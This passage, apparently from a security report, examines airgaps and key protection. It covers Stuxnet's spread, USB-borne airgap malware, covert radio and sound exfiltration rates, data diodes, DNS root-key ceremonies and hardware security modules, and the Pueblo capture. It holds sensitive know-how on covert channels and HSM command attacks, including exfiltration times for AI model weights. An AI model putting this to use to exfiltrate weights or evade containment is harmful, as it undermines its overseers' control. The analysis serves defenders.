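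The attackers started with companies that had a legitimate reason to exchange data with the plant. Every copy of Stuxnet recorded the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these records to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten original ones at five organisations with a presence in Iran. Researchers later named the five as Iranian firms that work on industrial control systems, according to Dark Reading. In Help Net Security's *First victims of the Stuxnet worm revealed*, Alexander Gostev of the security company Kaspersky called this a supply-chain attack.

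From these firms, Stuxnet spread by itself through local networks, on removable drives and inside the project files that engineers use to program controllers. The drives and files could carry it across the last airgap. When it reached a computer used to program controllers, it checked whether the controllers matched its target and, if they did, changed their code. It already contained everything required for the sabotage, so it needed no instructions from outside. Unlike data theft, sabotage does not require a way to get data out of the isolated network.

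It is not publicly known who carried Stuxnet into Natanz. Symantec suggested a contractor or an insider with a removable drive, but labelled its account speculation. The infection records make a contractor more likely. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) reports that these records led Symantec's Liam O'Murchu to conclude that every infection began outside the plant, contrary to earlier stories that Stuxnet had escaped from Natanz. If the computers' clocks were right, one of the first infections came only 12 hours after the attackers built that copy. This left little time to deliver a drive by hand, so the attackers may have reached some of the outside firms over the internet. According to an analysis quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet*, even careful contractors could not match the plant's security.

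An earlier version of Stuxnet, in circulation by November 2007, spread only through project files and tried to close valves in the plant, according to Symantec. Later versions could spread in more ways, which made them more likely to reach the target but harder to keep secret. A security firm reported Stuxnet in June 2010, a year after the date of the earliest copy then known. By that September it had infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran.

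### How much damage it did

In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz, more than a tenth of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Albright and colleagues worked this out from the IAEA's inspection reports. Officials close to the agency said that up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year, or up to about 220 in three months at a plant of this size, so normal failures do not explain the replacements.

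The link to Stuxnet is circumstantial but specific. The code contains a normal motor frequency of 1,064 hertz, the figure a government official had given for this type of centrifuge in 2008. It also contains a command to raise the frequency to 1,410 hertz, close to the point where the rotor would fly apart. Each increase lasted only 15 minutes, so Albright and colleagues calculate that the motors would have reached only 1,324 to 1,381 hertz, which might still have been enough to break the centrifuges. However, they could not confirm that Natanz had the frequency converters that Stuxnet looked for, and they could not rule out that the centrifuges failed because they were badly made.

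Iranian officials confirmed that malicious software had reached their nuclear sites. The head of the atomic energy organisation said his staff had caught it before it did any harm, but President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges".

The effect on the nuclear programme is more doubtful, since uranium output rose in the same months. Albright's team later concluded that the attack had helped to slow the programme but had not stopped the stockpile from growing, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Ralph Langner, a specialist in control-system security, thought the sabotage was meant to be gradual and expected the true number of damaged centrifuges to be much higher. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) called the evidence of any impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". Barzashka also argued that Iran had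 gained on balance, because it became more careful about security while the rest of the world believed the programme had suffered a major setback, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, according to the Cato Institute, an American think tank. This shows that the programme survived, but not how fast it would have grown without the attack.

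Stuxnet also hid the altered code from the engineers and switched off warnings about changes in speed. A single intrusion could therefore defeat both the controls and the alarms, much as a software fault could on the Therac-25. Each centrifuge had a vibration sensor that could make the plant empty the uranium gas from the machines before they broke, and Symantec found nothing in Stuxnet that would have prevented this. Nobody outside Iran knows whether the sensors saved any centrifuges, but a separate safety system can still work after an airgap has failed.

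### Removable drives in every known case

In 2008 a program called Agent.btz infected a classified US military network. It spread on removable drives, and the Department of Defense responded by banning flash drives, according to *Mind The Gap*, a survey of attacks on airgapped systems (Guri, 2024). Researchers disagree about who was behind the attack.

A review by the security company ESET (2021) provides the best evidence on how typical these two cases are. It compared all 17 sets of tools then known to have been built for attacking airgapped networks. All 17 attacked Windows computers and used USB drives to move data across the gap. All were for espionage, although at least one could also do sabotage. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on Windows automatically running programs from a newly inserted drive. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using heat,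 sound or radio to cross an airgap.

With most of the 17 tools, the attacker infected an internet-connected computer without going near the target, then waited for an employee to plug in a drive. The malicious software copied itself onto the drive, and the employee unknowingly carried it to the isolated network. On a later trip, the same drive could bring stolen files back. About half of the tools could only send data out, so the attackers could not send them new commands once the tools were inside the network. A few tools needed an accomplice on site.

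The share of 100 per cent does not rule out other routes. Discovered attacks are not a random sample of all attacks, and a radio transmission may leave less evidence than an infected drive. Security companies find much new malicious software through automatic reports from their customers' computers, but isolated computers send none, and several of the 17 tools were active for years before anyone exposed them. ESET also counted only tools that communicated with the attacker across the gap, so sabotage software already installed on a supplier's computer when it arrived would not have qualified if it never sent or received anything.

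Even so, the review is a good guide to what a defender should do first. Strict control of removable drives would have obstructed every attack it lists, unlike shielding a room against radio leaks, which would have obstructed none. Attackers who could no longer use drives could switch to other methods, but these would be slower, more expensive or riskier.

There is little sign that attackers have had to move beyond USB drives. ESET has since reported that a group called GoldenJackal stole information from isolated computers of European governments on at least three occasions, again with USB drives. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports that the group had targeted governments for five years. Guri's survey and his other work mention two further campaigns from 2023, both of which also used USB drives.

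### Radio, sound and the size of a secret

Researchers have shown in the laboratory that covert channels can carry data out of an isolated computer. Any activity in a computer produces some radio emission, heat or noise, so a program that controls the activity can vary these to represent ones and zeros. A nearby receiver turns the pattern back into data. The program must already be on the isolated computer, so the attacker first needs another way to put it there.

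*RAMBO* (Guri, 2024) describes a radio signal produced by a computer's memory. Guri tested three desktop computers with a laboratory radio receiver. At 1,000 bits per second, the signal was readable up to 3 metres away, with 2 to 4 per cent of the bits wrong at that distance. At 100 bits per second, he received it without errors at 7 metres. Above 5,000 bits per second, errors mostly exceeded 5 per cent.

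Other channels are faster or reach further. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the cable between a computer and its monitor to send signals that an ordinary commercial radio receiver could pick up. Their maximum rate was 21,600 bits per second and their maximum distance was 87.5 metres, though not both at once. They also list earlier experiments, the fastest of which reached 300,000 bits per second within 3 metres. The receiver in *SmartAttack* (Guri, 2025) is an infected smartwatch on an employee's wrist, which listens for sound too high for people to hear. At Guri's example setting of 50 milliseconds per bit, it receives 20 bits per second.

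The time needed to steal something is its size in bits divided by the rate. A typical encryption key has 256 bits, and a terabyte has 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1,000 bits per second,

256 / 1,000 ≈ 0.26 seconds for the key

8 × 10¹² / 1,000 = 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years, for the terabyte

The table gives the same calculation for the other rates, ignoring errors and interruptions.

| Channel | Bits per second | 256-bit key | One terabyte |
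|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, fastest experiment | 300,000 | Under 1 millisecond | 10 months |
| Monitor cable | 21,600 | 12 milliseconds | 12 years |
| Memory, at up to 3 metres | 1,000 | 0.26 seconds | 250 years |
| Memory, at up to 7 metres | 100 | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| Sound to a smartwatch | 20 | 13 seconds | 13,000 years |

The terabyte file is about 31 billion times as large as the key, so any realistic channel slow enough to protect the key would be too slow for any other use. Slowness does protect the terabyte file, because even the fastest channel would have to run for ten months without anyone noticing the signal or moving the receiver. An airgap therefore protects large files, such as the weights of a big AI model, much better than small secrets, such as passwords and keys. Some designers of AI data centres want to exploit this by capping outgoing bandwidth or placing one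 airgapped network inside another.

The slowness of covert channels does not always protect a large file. If 1,000 infected computers could each transmit at 1,000 bits per second without interfering with one another, they could send the terabyte in three months. An attacker who already has an encrypted copy of the file, for instance from a stolen backup, needs only the 256-bit key. A removable drive that writes 100 megabytes per second can copy the whole terabyte in less than three hours, and a person can walk out with it. According to Guri's survey, Edward Snowden reportedly copied classified US documents to portable storage. For large files, controlling drives and the people who carry them matters far more than stopping radio leaks.

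Small secrets need protection against covert channels, but every method Guri considers in *RAMBO* has a drawback. A copper enclosure about a millimetre thick blocked the signal, but he considers this too expensive to use widely. Software that watches for suspicious memory activity raises many false alarms, because hundreds of ordinary processes constantly use the memory. Jamming the signal from inside slows the computer down. Keeping radio receivers several metres away is simpler but takes up space. It also may not be enough, since Sun and colleagues received signals at more than ten times the distance in Guri's test. They found that common standards for airgapped systems barely cover commercial radio devices within about 100 metres.

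These experiments show what is physically possible, but an attacker could not necessarily rely on the same results, because the researchers knew where the computer was, controlled its software and could put the receiver where they liked. Guri warns that heavy activity on the same computer might interrupt his signal. Reception would probably also be worse in a hall full of busy machines than in a laboratory.

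### One-way links and scanning stations

Many isolated networks need data so often that carrying it on drives is impractical. A data diode lets a network receive data over a cable but not send it. In a common design, an optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light sensor on the receiving side. The receiving side has no light source, so no software can make it send data back.

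Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, distinguish a hardware diode from an ordinary connection whose settings forbid outgoing traffic. The ordinary connection is one-way only while the software works correctly and nobody changes the settings, but the diode remains one-way even if an attacker controls every computer on both sides.

If a network holds secrets, its diode should point inwards, so that data can enter but not leave. If it runs machinery, the diode should point outwards, so that engineers elsewhere can read the plant's measurements but cannot send it commands. An inward diode would still let in a program like Stuxnet, and an outward one would still give a spy a fast way to send out secrets.

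Computers normally confirm what they have received, and the sender repeats anything that got lost. Across a diode the sender gets no confirmation, so it may send everything twice. This guards against random packet loss, but if the receiver is switched off, both copies are lost.

Srinivasan and Vasu, who have applied for a patent on parts of their design, prove that a remote attacker cannot reach an isolated AI terminal fed by a one-way link, but their definition of a remote attacker excludes anyone who can get a USB drive into the terminal. ESET's review shows that remote attackers have often done this, with an unsuspecting employee carrying the drive. Srinivasan and Vasu also acknowledge that harmful data could enter through the link itself. They propose that the terminal check a digital signature, which proves who sent the data, before it processes anything. This works only while the signing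 key is secret. Stuxnet's makers obtained signing certificates belonging to two legitimate companies and used them to make parts of the program look trustworthy.

Where drives are still necessary, many sites check them at a scanning station, a separate computer near the entrance that searches for known malicious software. Stricter stations allow only certain types of file and copy them to a clean drive that belongs to the site, which leaves behind anything hidden in the visitor's drive itself. A filter that rejects shortcuts and programs would have blocked the method used by most of the 17 tools that ESET examined.

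Scanning is much weaker against software that nobody has seen before. Stuxnet exploited four flaws in Windows that Microsoft had not yet fixed, and for its first year no scanner would have had a description of it. File filters would have had trouble with it too, because it could hide in the project files that engineers needed to bring in. The scanning station is also a potential common cause of failure, because every visitor's drive passes through it and a drive that infects it may lead it to infect all the clean ones.

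### The daily cost of isolation

An isolated computer does not receive security updates automatically. Somebody has to download them elsewhere, check them and carry them in, so the computer may run for months with flaws that attackers already know about. One of the flaws that Stuxnet used to spread was two years old. In the decade before ESET's review, Microsoft fixed more than ten critical flaws in how Windows handles shortcut files, and none of those fixes could protect an isolated computer until somebody carried it in. According to ESET's announcement of the review, its researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warned that airgaps do not stop attackers from exploiting "outdated systems or poor employee habits".

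More frequent updates fix old flaws sooner, but each delivery is another chance of infection, so a site has to balance the two risks. If one drive in 1,000 carries something that the scanning station misses, a site that brings in one drive a day has a 31 per cent chance of at least one infection in a year, and a site that brings in ten a day has a 97 per cent chance. An inward data diode helps by replacing many of the drives, but the updates it carries need the same checks.

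Manual transfers also take up working time. If scanning and recording a drive takes 20 minutes, ten drives a day take a staff member more than three hours. Other people have to wait for their files, and some will look for a quicker way, such as a personal drive or a temporary cable to another network. Sites have little reason to publish how often this happens. People are most likely to follow a rule against removable drives if the approved route is quick enough that they have no reason to avoid it.

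Stricter isolation also removes useful functions. Removing a computer's speakers blocks some ways of sending data by sound, but the computer can no longer play sound, and researchers have still sent data using the noise of cooling fans. Isolation also makes an intrusion harder to investigate, because outside experts cannot connect to the network or receive automatic reports from it.

In *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) recommend airgapped AI systems for national defence and critical infrastructure, mainly because the operator of a cloud service can see everything its customers type. Running the model on an isolated network prevents this, but the organisation then has to bring every new version of the model onto the network, and a file that large is difficult to inspect for anything harmful.

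## The internet root key and the hardware that will not release it

A cryptographic key is small enough to leak from an isolated computer in seconds, so people who guard very valuable keys want more than an airgap. They keep each key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-protected computer that uses the key on request but does not reveal it in readable form. The root key of the internet's domain name system is kept this way. Its operators publish their rules and broadcast the occasions when they use it, so outsiders know far more about its protection than about the locks on a nuclear weapon.

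### What the key signs

The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. Its original design offers little protection against forged answers, which an attacker can use to redirect email or lead people to a fake website, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures. A signature made at the root confirms the key for .org, a signature made with that key confirms the key for example.org, and so on. A resolver, the computer that looks up names for its users, can check the whole chain if it already has the public half of the root key signing key (KSK). The private half makes the signatures and must stay secret.

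ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the KSK through its IANA function. The KSK signs only the list of keys in use at the root, while the American company Verisign signs the root's contents every day with a different key. A month or two before each KSK signing, Verisign prepares the list for the next calendar quarter, divided into nine slots of about ten days, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). IANA therefore needs the KSK only about four times a year and can keep the hardware that holds it switched off in a safe the rest of the time.

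The root key poses another always/never problem, because IANA must always be able to sign with it and nobody else ever should. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits each signature's validity to 21 days. If IANA became unable to sign, the supply of signatures would run out within months, and resolvers that check them would start rejecting correct answers. A thief who copied the key could approve a false list of keys and forge answers for any name, at least for victims whose traffic the thief could intercept.

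### Doors, safes and smartcards

IANA has two complete sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) requires at least four successive barriers at each site, with the inner barriers harder to force than the outer ones. The table lists them from the outside in. The details of the safes and boxes come from IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) and from APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), a first-hand account by one of the outside key holders.

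| Barrier | What it takes to pass |
|---|---|
| Outer doors | A badge and a second form of identification |
| Ceremony room and safe room | Two authorised people together |
| Equipment safe, with the HSMs and a laptop | One person's combination |
| Credential safe, with the deposit boxes | Another person's combination |
| Deposit box | Two keys, one from the staff and one from an outside key holder |
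| HSM | Smartcards from three of the seven boxes |

If the power fails, the electronic doors stay locked. IANA also treats any loss of contact with its monitoring system as an intrusion. The equipment must be at least 10 metres from any unmonitored public area. Sun and colleagues received a computer's radio signals from much further away, so being switched off most of the year probably protects the equipment better than the distance does.

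The outside key holders, called crypto officers, must not belong to ICANN or Verisign. Each site has seven, and any three can activate the module. The number required is a compromise between the risk that dishonest officers collude and the risk that too few officers can attend. Suppose each officer has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest and a 10 per cent chance of being unable to attend, all independently.

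| Officers needed | Enough are dishonest | Too few can attend |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 6.8% | 1 in 10 million |
| 3 of 7 | 1 in 29,000 | 1 in 5,700 |
| 5 of 7 | 1 in 480 million | 2.6% |
| 7 of 7 | 1 in 100 trillion | 52% |

Three of seven does well on both counts, which suits a task with a quarterly deadline. IANA requires five of seven people from a separate group to rebuild the key from its backups after a disaster, but that task is rarer and the people can take longer to assemble. Dishonest officers would also need help from the staff, because the cards are useless without the module in the other safe.

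IANA sets the PIN on every card to 11223344 and publishes it. The protection comes from possession of the cards. Unlike the Minuteman's eight zeros, the PIN is not presented as a barrier, and because it is public, an officer who forgets it can look it up.

IANA uses the key at public ceremonies, which it streams live and archives with the audit material. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) records one held in Culpeper on 30 April 2026 to sign the keys for the third quarter and destroy two HSMs. Between ceremonies, cards and modules stay in sealed bags with serial numbers. Public viewing makes it hard for staff to sign something improper during a ceremony, though it does not prevent burglary. The bags make it hard for staff to sign something improper in secret at other times.

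### How a module keeps its key

The module of this kind with the best public description is the IBM 4758, a card from the late 1990s that plugged into an ordinary computer. Banks used it to protect customers' PINs. Sean Smith and Steve Weingart, who worked on it at IBM, described its design in *Building a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (1999).

The card had its own processor and a source of random numbers, so it could create a key internally without anyone seeing it. It kept a master key in a small memory and used it to encrypt the bank's other keys, which the bank could store on an ordinary disk. To use one of these keys, the bank's computer sent the card the encrypted key, some data and a command. The card decrypted the key internally, did the calculation and returned only the result.

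IBM's engineers wrapped the electronics in a flexible mesh of fine conducting lines and sealed it in resin. Drilling or cutting through the mesh would break a line or connect two of them, and a circuit would detect the change. The lines were not metal and closely resembled the resin, so an attacker would have trouble finding and bridging them.

The secrets were in memory that loses its contents without power, and a battery powered it whenever the computer was off. When the circuit detected an intrusion, it cut the power and connected the memory to ground. This is the simplest form of zeroization, and it doesn't depend on software working at that moment. The later nuclear code locks follow the same reasoning.

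An attacker might try to make the memory keep its contents long enough to read them. Extreme cold has this effect, and radiation such as X-rays can too. Unusual voltages can make a processor skip a check. The card therefore had temperature, voltage and radiation sensors that also triggered the erasure. A bit that stays in the same place for years can leave a physical trace, so some modules regularly move or invert their stored secrets.

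Each sensor is another possible cause of a false trigger. The card would erase itself if it became too cold in transit, so IBM shipped it in insulated packaging. Removing both batteries also erased it. Erasure destroyed the factory-made key that the card used for attestation, which means proving its identity and software to others. The card could then never pass as genuine again, even if nobody had tampered with it. Designers of tamper-responsive AI chips would face the same problem with far more expensive hardware.

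### The four FIPS 140 levels

Buyers cannot easily test such claims themselves, so many rely on FIPS 140, a US government standard with four levels. Each level includes the requirements of those below it.

| Level | Main physical requirement | Login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | None required |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering | By role |
| 3 | A hard case, and erasure of secrets if someone opens a cover | By individual |
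| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any side, and protection against abnormal temperature and voltage | By individual, with several factors under the newer version |

FIPS 140-3 has replaced FIPS 140-2, the older version of the standard, and defines the levels somewhat differently. The last FIPS 140-2 validations reached their deadline on 21 September 2026. According to ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024), they then move to a historical list, and the government's validation programme still supports buying and using the modules for existing systems. This change in status does not weaken the hardware, but new systems need a module validated under FIPS 140-3.

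The old modules for the root key, called Keyper, had reached Level 4 of FIPS 140-2. IANA now also accepts modules at the lower Level 3 of the newer standard, FIPS 140-3, including ones still under review, and has moved to a Level 3 design, the Thales Luna. The main difference, in ICANN's view, is that a Level 4 module monitors for intrusion even when switched off. This requires constant power, so a long-life battery can become a single point of failure. ICANN wanted a module that could sit in a safe without external power for long periods and still hold its key at the next ceremony.

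That is a good reason to avoid depending on a battery. ICANN's other argument, that its response would be the same at either level if intruders reached the modules, is weaker. Level 4 could still reduce the danger before ICANN responded, because the module might already have erased the key. Resolvers that update automatically wait at least 30 days before they trust a new root key, so a thief who extracted the old one would have time to use it. The case for Level 3 therefore depends on the doors, safes and guards, which would have to keep a thief from having the module for long.

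The Luna also removes a separation between the sites. The Keyper used separate keys to control authorisation and backups, but the Luna uses one key for both, so the credentials at the two sites are identical. ICANN accepts this because each officer's deposit-box key still works at only one site, though the separation now depends on a physical barrier instead of the hardware.

### Permitted commands that combine badly

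A module that withstands every physical attack can still leak secrets through the commands it carries out. Around 2000, Ross Anderson and Mike Bond at the University of Cambridge began to look for harmful sequences of permitted commands. Jolyon Clulow, working in South Africa, found similar problems. The attacker is usually an insider, such as a bank programmer, who is allowed to send commands but not to see the keys.

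Clulow's *On the Security of PKCS#11* (2003) examined a widely used standard set of commands. One command, needed for backups, encrypts a secret key with a second key and exports the result. Another routine command decrypts data with a chosen key. If the module allows the second key to do both jobs, a user can export the secret key and then have the module decrypt it, which exposes the key in plain form without breaking any of the module's rules.

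Other flaws came from inputs that the designers had not expected. One bank module built a key from two halves, supplied by two people so that neither would know the whole. It combined them with an operation that gives zero when both numbers are equal, but it did not check that the halves were different. One insider could therefore defeat the two-person rule by entering the same half twice. This produced a key of all zeros, and the insider could then have the module export real keys encrypted under it.

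A module can also leak a secret one answer at a time. In *Decimalisation Table Attacks for PIN Cracking* (2003), Bond and Piotr Zieliński studied a command that only confirmed whether a guess at a customer's PIN was right. The caller could choose the conversion table the module used in the check. By varying the table, an insider could learn something about the digits from each answer and find a four-digit PIN in about 15 guesses on average, instead of the 5,000 the designers had expected.

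The IBM 4758 was vulnerable too. Many of its keys belonged to a cipher called DES, which has 2⁵⁶ possible keys. A machine that tries 2²⁵ of them per second, about 33 million, would need up to

2⁵⁶ / 2²⁵ = 2³¹ seconds, or about 68 years

to find a particular one. But the card would make new keys on request. If an insider collects 2¹⁴ of them (16,384) and is content to find any one, the expected search becomes 2¹⁴ times shorter:

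2³¹ / 2¹⁴ = 2¹⁷ seconds, or about a day and a half

Bond and Richard Clayton demonstrated this in 2001 with a circuit board that cost just under $1,000. Once they knew one weak key, they used other permitted commands to obtain much stronger ones. They did not tamper with the card's hardware, which had been the first to reach Level 4. The certificate covered the hardware and its basic start-up software, but not the banking software that interpreted the commands.

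IBM issued corrected software in early 2002. The general solution is to give each key a single purpose and record that purpose in a way the caller cannot alter, so that a key for exporting other keys can never decrypt data. Designers can also reject suspicious inputs, hold tables constant inside the module and turn off commands that nobody needs.

These repairs remove functions that some customers want. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel, 2010) describes a program that searched for harmful sequences of commands on 17 commercial devices. Nine were vulnerable, seven years after Clulow's paper, and the other eight offered severely restricted functions. The paper also describes a secure configuration that keeps more of the functions, so security does not always require such severe restrictions. But checking each command separately does not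 rule out harmful sequences, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly with the number of commands.

ICANN listed support for PKCS#11 among the criteria for its new modules, so the problem is relevant to the root key. It matters less there than in a bank because the root module receives only a few commands, from a published script and in front of witnesses, whereas a bank's module may receive commands all day with nobody watching. The root module cannot check whether the list of keys it signs is genuine, so IANA's policy requires either a cryptographic link to the previous list or confirmation by a recognised representative of Verisign.

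### Backing up a key that nobody can read

If a key exists in only one module, a circuit board failure can destroy it. The usual solution is to let the module export the key in encrypted form. The Keyper exported the KSK to smartcards, encrypted under a second key called the storage master key. The Luna copies it to special backup modules, which accept it only with the right credentials. In both cases, IANA makes two copies for each site.

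The encrypted copy is only as safe as the key that decrypts it, and protecting that key ultimately depends on people. For the Keyper, IANA split the storage master key among seven people, any five of whom could rebuild it. If three lost their shares, the other four could not rebuild the key, so IANA asks every holder once a year to prove that they still have theirs.

Transport between the sites is another weak point. Staff with trusted roles must carry the copies themselves, in sealed bags, and a new key cannot enter use until every copy has arrived. If anyone loses track of a copy on the way, IANA must treat the key as compromised and never put it into service. IANA can be this strict because nobody depends on the new key yet, so abandoning it is much easier than abandoning one already in use.

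### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, workers were replacing the locks on the two safes because the locks' manufacturer had discontinued them. The first replacement went well, but the old lock on the second safe failed to open. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) assured users that the contents were safe and that DNSSEC would not be interrupted.

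A locksmith had to drill through the safe, following the manufacturer's instructions. APNIC's author recalls that the job was expected to take "a matter of few hours" but took two days. The drilling began on Friday and the ceremony took place on Saturday evening, 15 February. The organisers had found three crypto officers who could stay, the minimum needed. If one had needed to fly home, the organisers would have had to bring in a replacement, reconvene later or use the Culpeper site.

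The lock kept everyone out when it failed, which is the right way for a barrier protecting a secret to fail. The delay did little harm because IANA signs well before the signatures are needed and there was a second site. The delay also gives a rough idea of how long the safe would resist someone with the right tools, although a burglar could work less carefully than a locksmith.

The pandemic a few weeks later was a greater danger because it affected every traveller and both sites at once. The table above assumes that officers' absences are independent, so it doesn't account for a common cause like this one. ICANN's board warned of a "high risk of widespread outages" if no ceremony could take place (Murphy, 2020, *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*).

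One option was to use the officers' cards without the officers, either by having them send in their deposit-box keys or by drilling the boxes open. On a mailing list, Myasoedov (2020) objected that this would "shatter confidence" in the whole arrangement. ICANN used a version of this option at the ceremony on 23 April 2020, where staff stood in for four officers who had sent in their keys (Digital Watch, *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, 2020).

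The objection had merit. The officers are there so that the staff cannot use the key alone, and that day the staff had everything they needed to do so. But the officers had agreed to it, and the alternative risked the outage that the key's protectors are also supposed to prevent. IANA also changed its policy that April so that in an emergency it can make signatures further in advance and store them until needed. This reduces the pressure to hold a ceremony in bad conditions, but it leaves more signatures to guard. Attendance at ceremonies did not return to normal until 2022.

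### The manufacturer stops, and the key has to change

In April 2023 IANA learned that the Keyper's manufacturer was leaving the business and would offer no successor. Years earlier, ICANN had replaced its first modules with a newer model from the same vendor, partly because that model could import the existing key. This time there was no newer model, and according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023), the Keyper had no function for moving a key to another company's device. The same restriction kept thieves from extracting the key.

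IANA bought spare Keypers, which could have kept the old key usable for years, but it did not want to rely on unsupported equipment. The alternative was to make a new key in a new module and get every validating resolver on the internet to trust it. IANA had just created another key on the Keyper in 2023, but never put it into service because the key would have outlived the support for its hardware (Wessels and Arends, 2026, *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*).

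Verisign's daily signing key depended on the same product, so one company's business decision threatened both keys. In *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update*, Wessels (2025) announced that Verisign would also move to Thales from July 2025, so the two keys still share a supplier. Thales is a much larger manufacturer, and ICANN gave its size and likely longevity as a major reason for the choice.

The new key, KSK-2024, first appeared in the root in January 2025. Resolvers that update automatically accept a new key only if the old one has signed it and it has remained in place for at least 30 days, so a thief would have to keep control for a month before those resolvers trusted a false key. IANA allowed 21 months for the changeover. It had postponed the first such change from 2017 to 2018 because confusing signals from resolvers left it unsure how many were ready.

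The change took place as planned on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, says that ICANN confirmed its completion on 15 October and was assessing reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found only isolated problems in the first days and no major disruption. One administrator reported that mail had stopped on servers with older versions of the Ubuntu operating system, and the owner of an Asus router found that its software had only the old key.

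IANA is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and then destroy its copies at each site, along with the remaining Keypers. ICANN plans to create the next key in 2027, using a different signature method, and to retire the current one in 2029.

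## Destroying secrets before capture: USS Pueblo and the Hainan EP-3

A crew about to lose a ship or aircraft full of secrets may have less than an hour to destroy them, possibly under fire, whereas IANA can plan the destruction of an old root key months ahead and carry it out in a locked room. North Korea seized the USS Pueblo in January 1968, and a US Navy EP-3 surveillance aircraft made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan in April 2001. Both crews had to destroy equipment and documents mostly by hand, and both left a lot of usable material behind.

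The National Security Agency (NSA) has declassified its reviews of the Pueblo's capture, including *Cryptologic/Cryptographic Damage Assessment* and *Cryptographic Damage Assessment* (1969), which covers only the cipher machines and keys. A joint Navy and NSA team wrote the report on the aircraft, *EP-3 Damage Assessment* (2001). Edward Snowden leaked it, and The Intercept published it with *Snowden Documents Reveal Scope of Secrets Exposed to China* (2017). The table compares the two cases using figures from these reviews.

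| | USS Pueblo, 1968 | EP-3, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20–40 minutes of destruction before the boarding | 29 minutes from collision to landing, then about 26 on the ground |
| Tools | Sledgehammers, axes, waste bins for burning, too few weighted bags | One small axe and an open hatch |
| Plan | Assigned nobody to the main safe for codes and keys | Had a checklist for each role, which nobody consulted |
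| Practice | None | One of the 24 people aboard had done a drill in flight |
| Destroyed or thrown out | About 5% of the intercept equipment | About 95% of the keys and codebooks |
| Captured | 50–80% of the classified documents | Most of the intelligence equipment and documents |
| Damage to intelligence | Unprecedented | Medium for tactical work against China, low overall |
| Damage to US communications | Minimal from the machines, more from the keys | Low |

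### The Pueblo

The Pueblo was on its first patrol, collecting radio and radar signals off the North Korean coast. When the North Koreans confronted it on 23 January, the order to prepare for destruction came fairly early, but according to NSA, the destruction did not start until the North Koreans opened fire. Technicians in the intelligence room started five or six minutes before the order to begin destruction reached them from the bridge.

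Sailors first tried to burn documents indoors, but the room filled with smoke, so they carried the waste bins out on deck. After about ten minutes, gunfire wounded several of them, one fatally. The destruction of codes and keys practically stopped at that point, although NSA found that the North Koreans did not board for another 30 minutes. The crew also ran out of weighted bags for sinking documents and filled laundry bags and mattress covers instead, but threw only one bag overboard. The estimate of captured documents spans a wide range because nobody knew how much torn paper the North Koreans could piece together.

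In the intelligence room, the crew had only a few axes and sledgehammers and little room to swing them. They battered the front panels of the equipment racks, which jammed the equipment in place and left most of the components behind them intact. In the cipher room, they spent 15 to 20 minutes smashing one machine and its rotors. They did not start on another until the North Koreans had boarded, and by then they could not find a hammer. NSA thought it highly probable that the North Koreans could build a working machine of each of the other three types from the surviving boards and spare parts.

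A cipher machine scrambles messages according to a key that its users change regularly, so someone who captures the machine still needs the right key to read them. The Pueblo carried the current keys and some for future months. It also still had the keys for November and December 1967, although Navy rules required the crew to destroy each month's keys by the 15th of the following month. Headquarters had posted a list authorising this, but the post office returned it undelivered. The rules applied even without the list, so officials assumed that the crew had followed them. They learned otherwise only when the crew came home 11 months later, and until then nobody had reviewed which old messages were at risk.

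NSA called the loss of information about intelligence methods "without precedence in U.S. cryptologic history". The captured papers showed how much the United States could learn from the communications of North Korea, China and North Vietnam, among others. NSA was much less worried about American messages. Users of the main cipher systems had orders to stop using the captured keys by the day after the seizure. Messages from 1 to 24 January were still exposed, as were those sent under the expired keys. NSA rated the threat from the captured machines as minimal because it thought an opponent was unlikely to obtain other keys.

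That judgement was too optimistic. A spy ring led by John Walker, a Navy communications specialist, sold keys to the Soviet Union from around the time of the capture until 1985. If North Korea shared the machines with the Soviet Union, as NSA thought likely, the Soviets had both the machines and the keys.

### The EP-3

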